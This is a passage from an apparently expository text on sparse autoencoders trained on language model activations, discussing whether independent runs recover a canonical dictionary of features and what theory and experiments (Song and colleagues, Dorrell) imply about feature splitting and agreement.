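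Song and colleagues think the theory gives reason to expect consistent features. They use a noiseless counterpart of Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, which requires every k-sparse code to be unique in both dictionaries. TopK enforces the sparsity, training reduces the error, and codes are unique if the encoder can recover every k-sparse code from its reconstruction. On this view, if two trained dictionaries disagree, training has not yet met the theorem's conditions.

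The theorem can't account for the observed agreement, because it requires k·C(N,k)² activations, which is more than 10¹⁹⁴ at the small reference size, and allows no residual. The better argument comes from Song and colleagues' experiments, which show that a mismatch in dictionary size lowers agreement even when a true dictionary exists. With 160 atoms for 80 true features, the SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, because the spare atoms differed between runs. With 80 atoms for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Cosines of about 0.80 on real activations are therefore compatible with a fixed set of true features. Song and colleagues also found that atoms with high cosines usually had similar descriptions, so the agreement extends to meaning.

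Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, starts from the objective instead. Without assuming anything about how the activations arose, he derives conditions that any dictionary and codes must satisfy if they minimise squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients. One condition concerns pairs of atoms, i and j. If we subtract the mean from atom j's coefficients and scale them so that the lowest value is −1, the negative of the cosine between the two atoms must lie within the range of these scaled values on the inputs where atom i is inactive.

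Suppose atom i stands for "dog" and atom j for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, so the only remaining value is −1 and the cosine must be 1. The atoms would have to be identical, so no optimal dictionary contains both features as separate atoms. An optimal dictionary can instead have one atom for labradors and another for other dogs. Finding these two atoms in an SAE therefore doesn't show that the language model represents dogs that way.

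Dorrell's analysis also explains why agreement might fall with width. If an activation is the sum of two perpendicular atoms with coefficients of 1, the penalty is 2. A single atom in the combined direction needs a coefficient of only 1.41, which lowers the penalty. Given enough atoms, the objective is lowest with a separate atom for every direction that occurs in the data, so larger dictionaries keep splitting features and there is no natural size at which the dictionary is complete. Paulo and Belrose draw a compatible conclusion from their measurements and recommend treating an SAE as a useful decomposition instead of a list of the model's true features.

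On an SAE for GPT-2, Dorrell found no violations of the pairwise condition among 14 million pairs on text like the training data, but did find violations on French and German text and on code. This shows that the objective shapes the dictionary to fit its data. It doesn't show whether true features exist, because independent sparse features would satisfy the same condition. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and they assume ideal codes instead of an encoder's output. Two runs could satisfy them with different dictionaries.

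If there is a canonical dictionary, agreement on both atoms and codes should approach 1 as training improves and k and N approach suitable values, and rare features should become stable with more data. Beyond some width, extra atoms should stay unused or duplicate existing ones. SAEs trained on the same language model but with different text should recover the same atoms for concepts found in both texts. The strongly reproducible atoms found by Gerasimov and colleagues and the benefit of longer training give some support to a canonical dictionary.

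If the sparse model is wrong, features should keep splitting as dictionaries grow, and training on different text should change how the SAE divides the same concepts. Runs should also learn different dictionaries even when their losses are equal and as low as possible. The falling agreement in wider dictionaries and the result with the five-step encoder both fit this prediction, though neither study shows that its SAEs had reached the lowest possible loss.

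Comparing many runs of one design would help distinguish the two explanations. If the runs with the lowest loss are the most similar to one another, better optimisation should bring SAEs closer to a common solution. If they differ from one another as much as the other runs do, the objective probably has several good solutions, and a researcher would need a reason besides low loss to prefer one.
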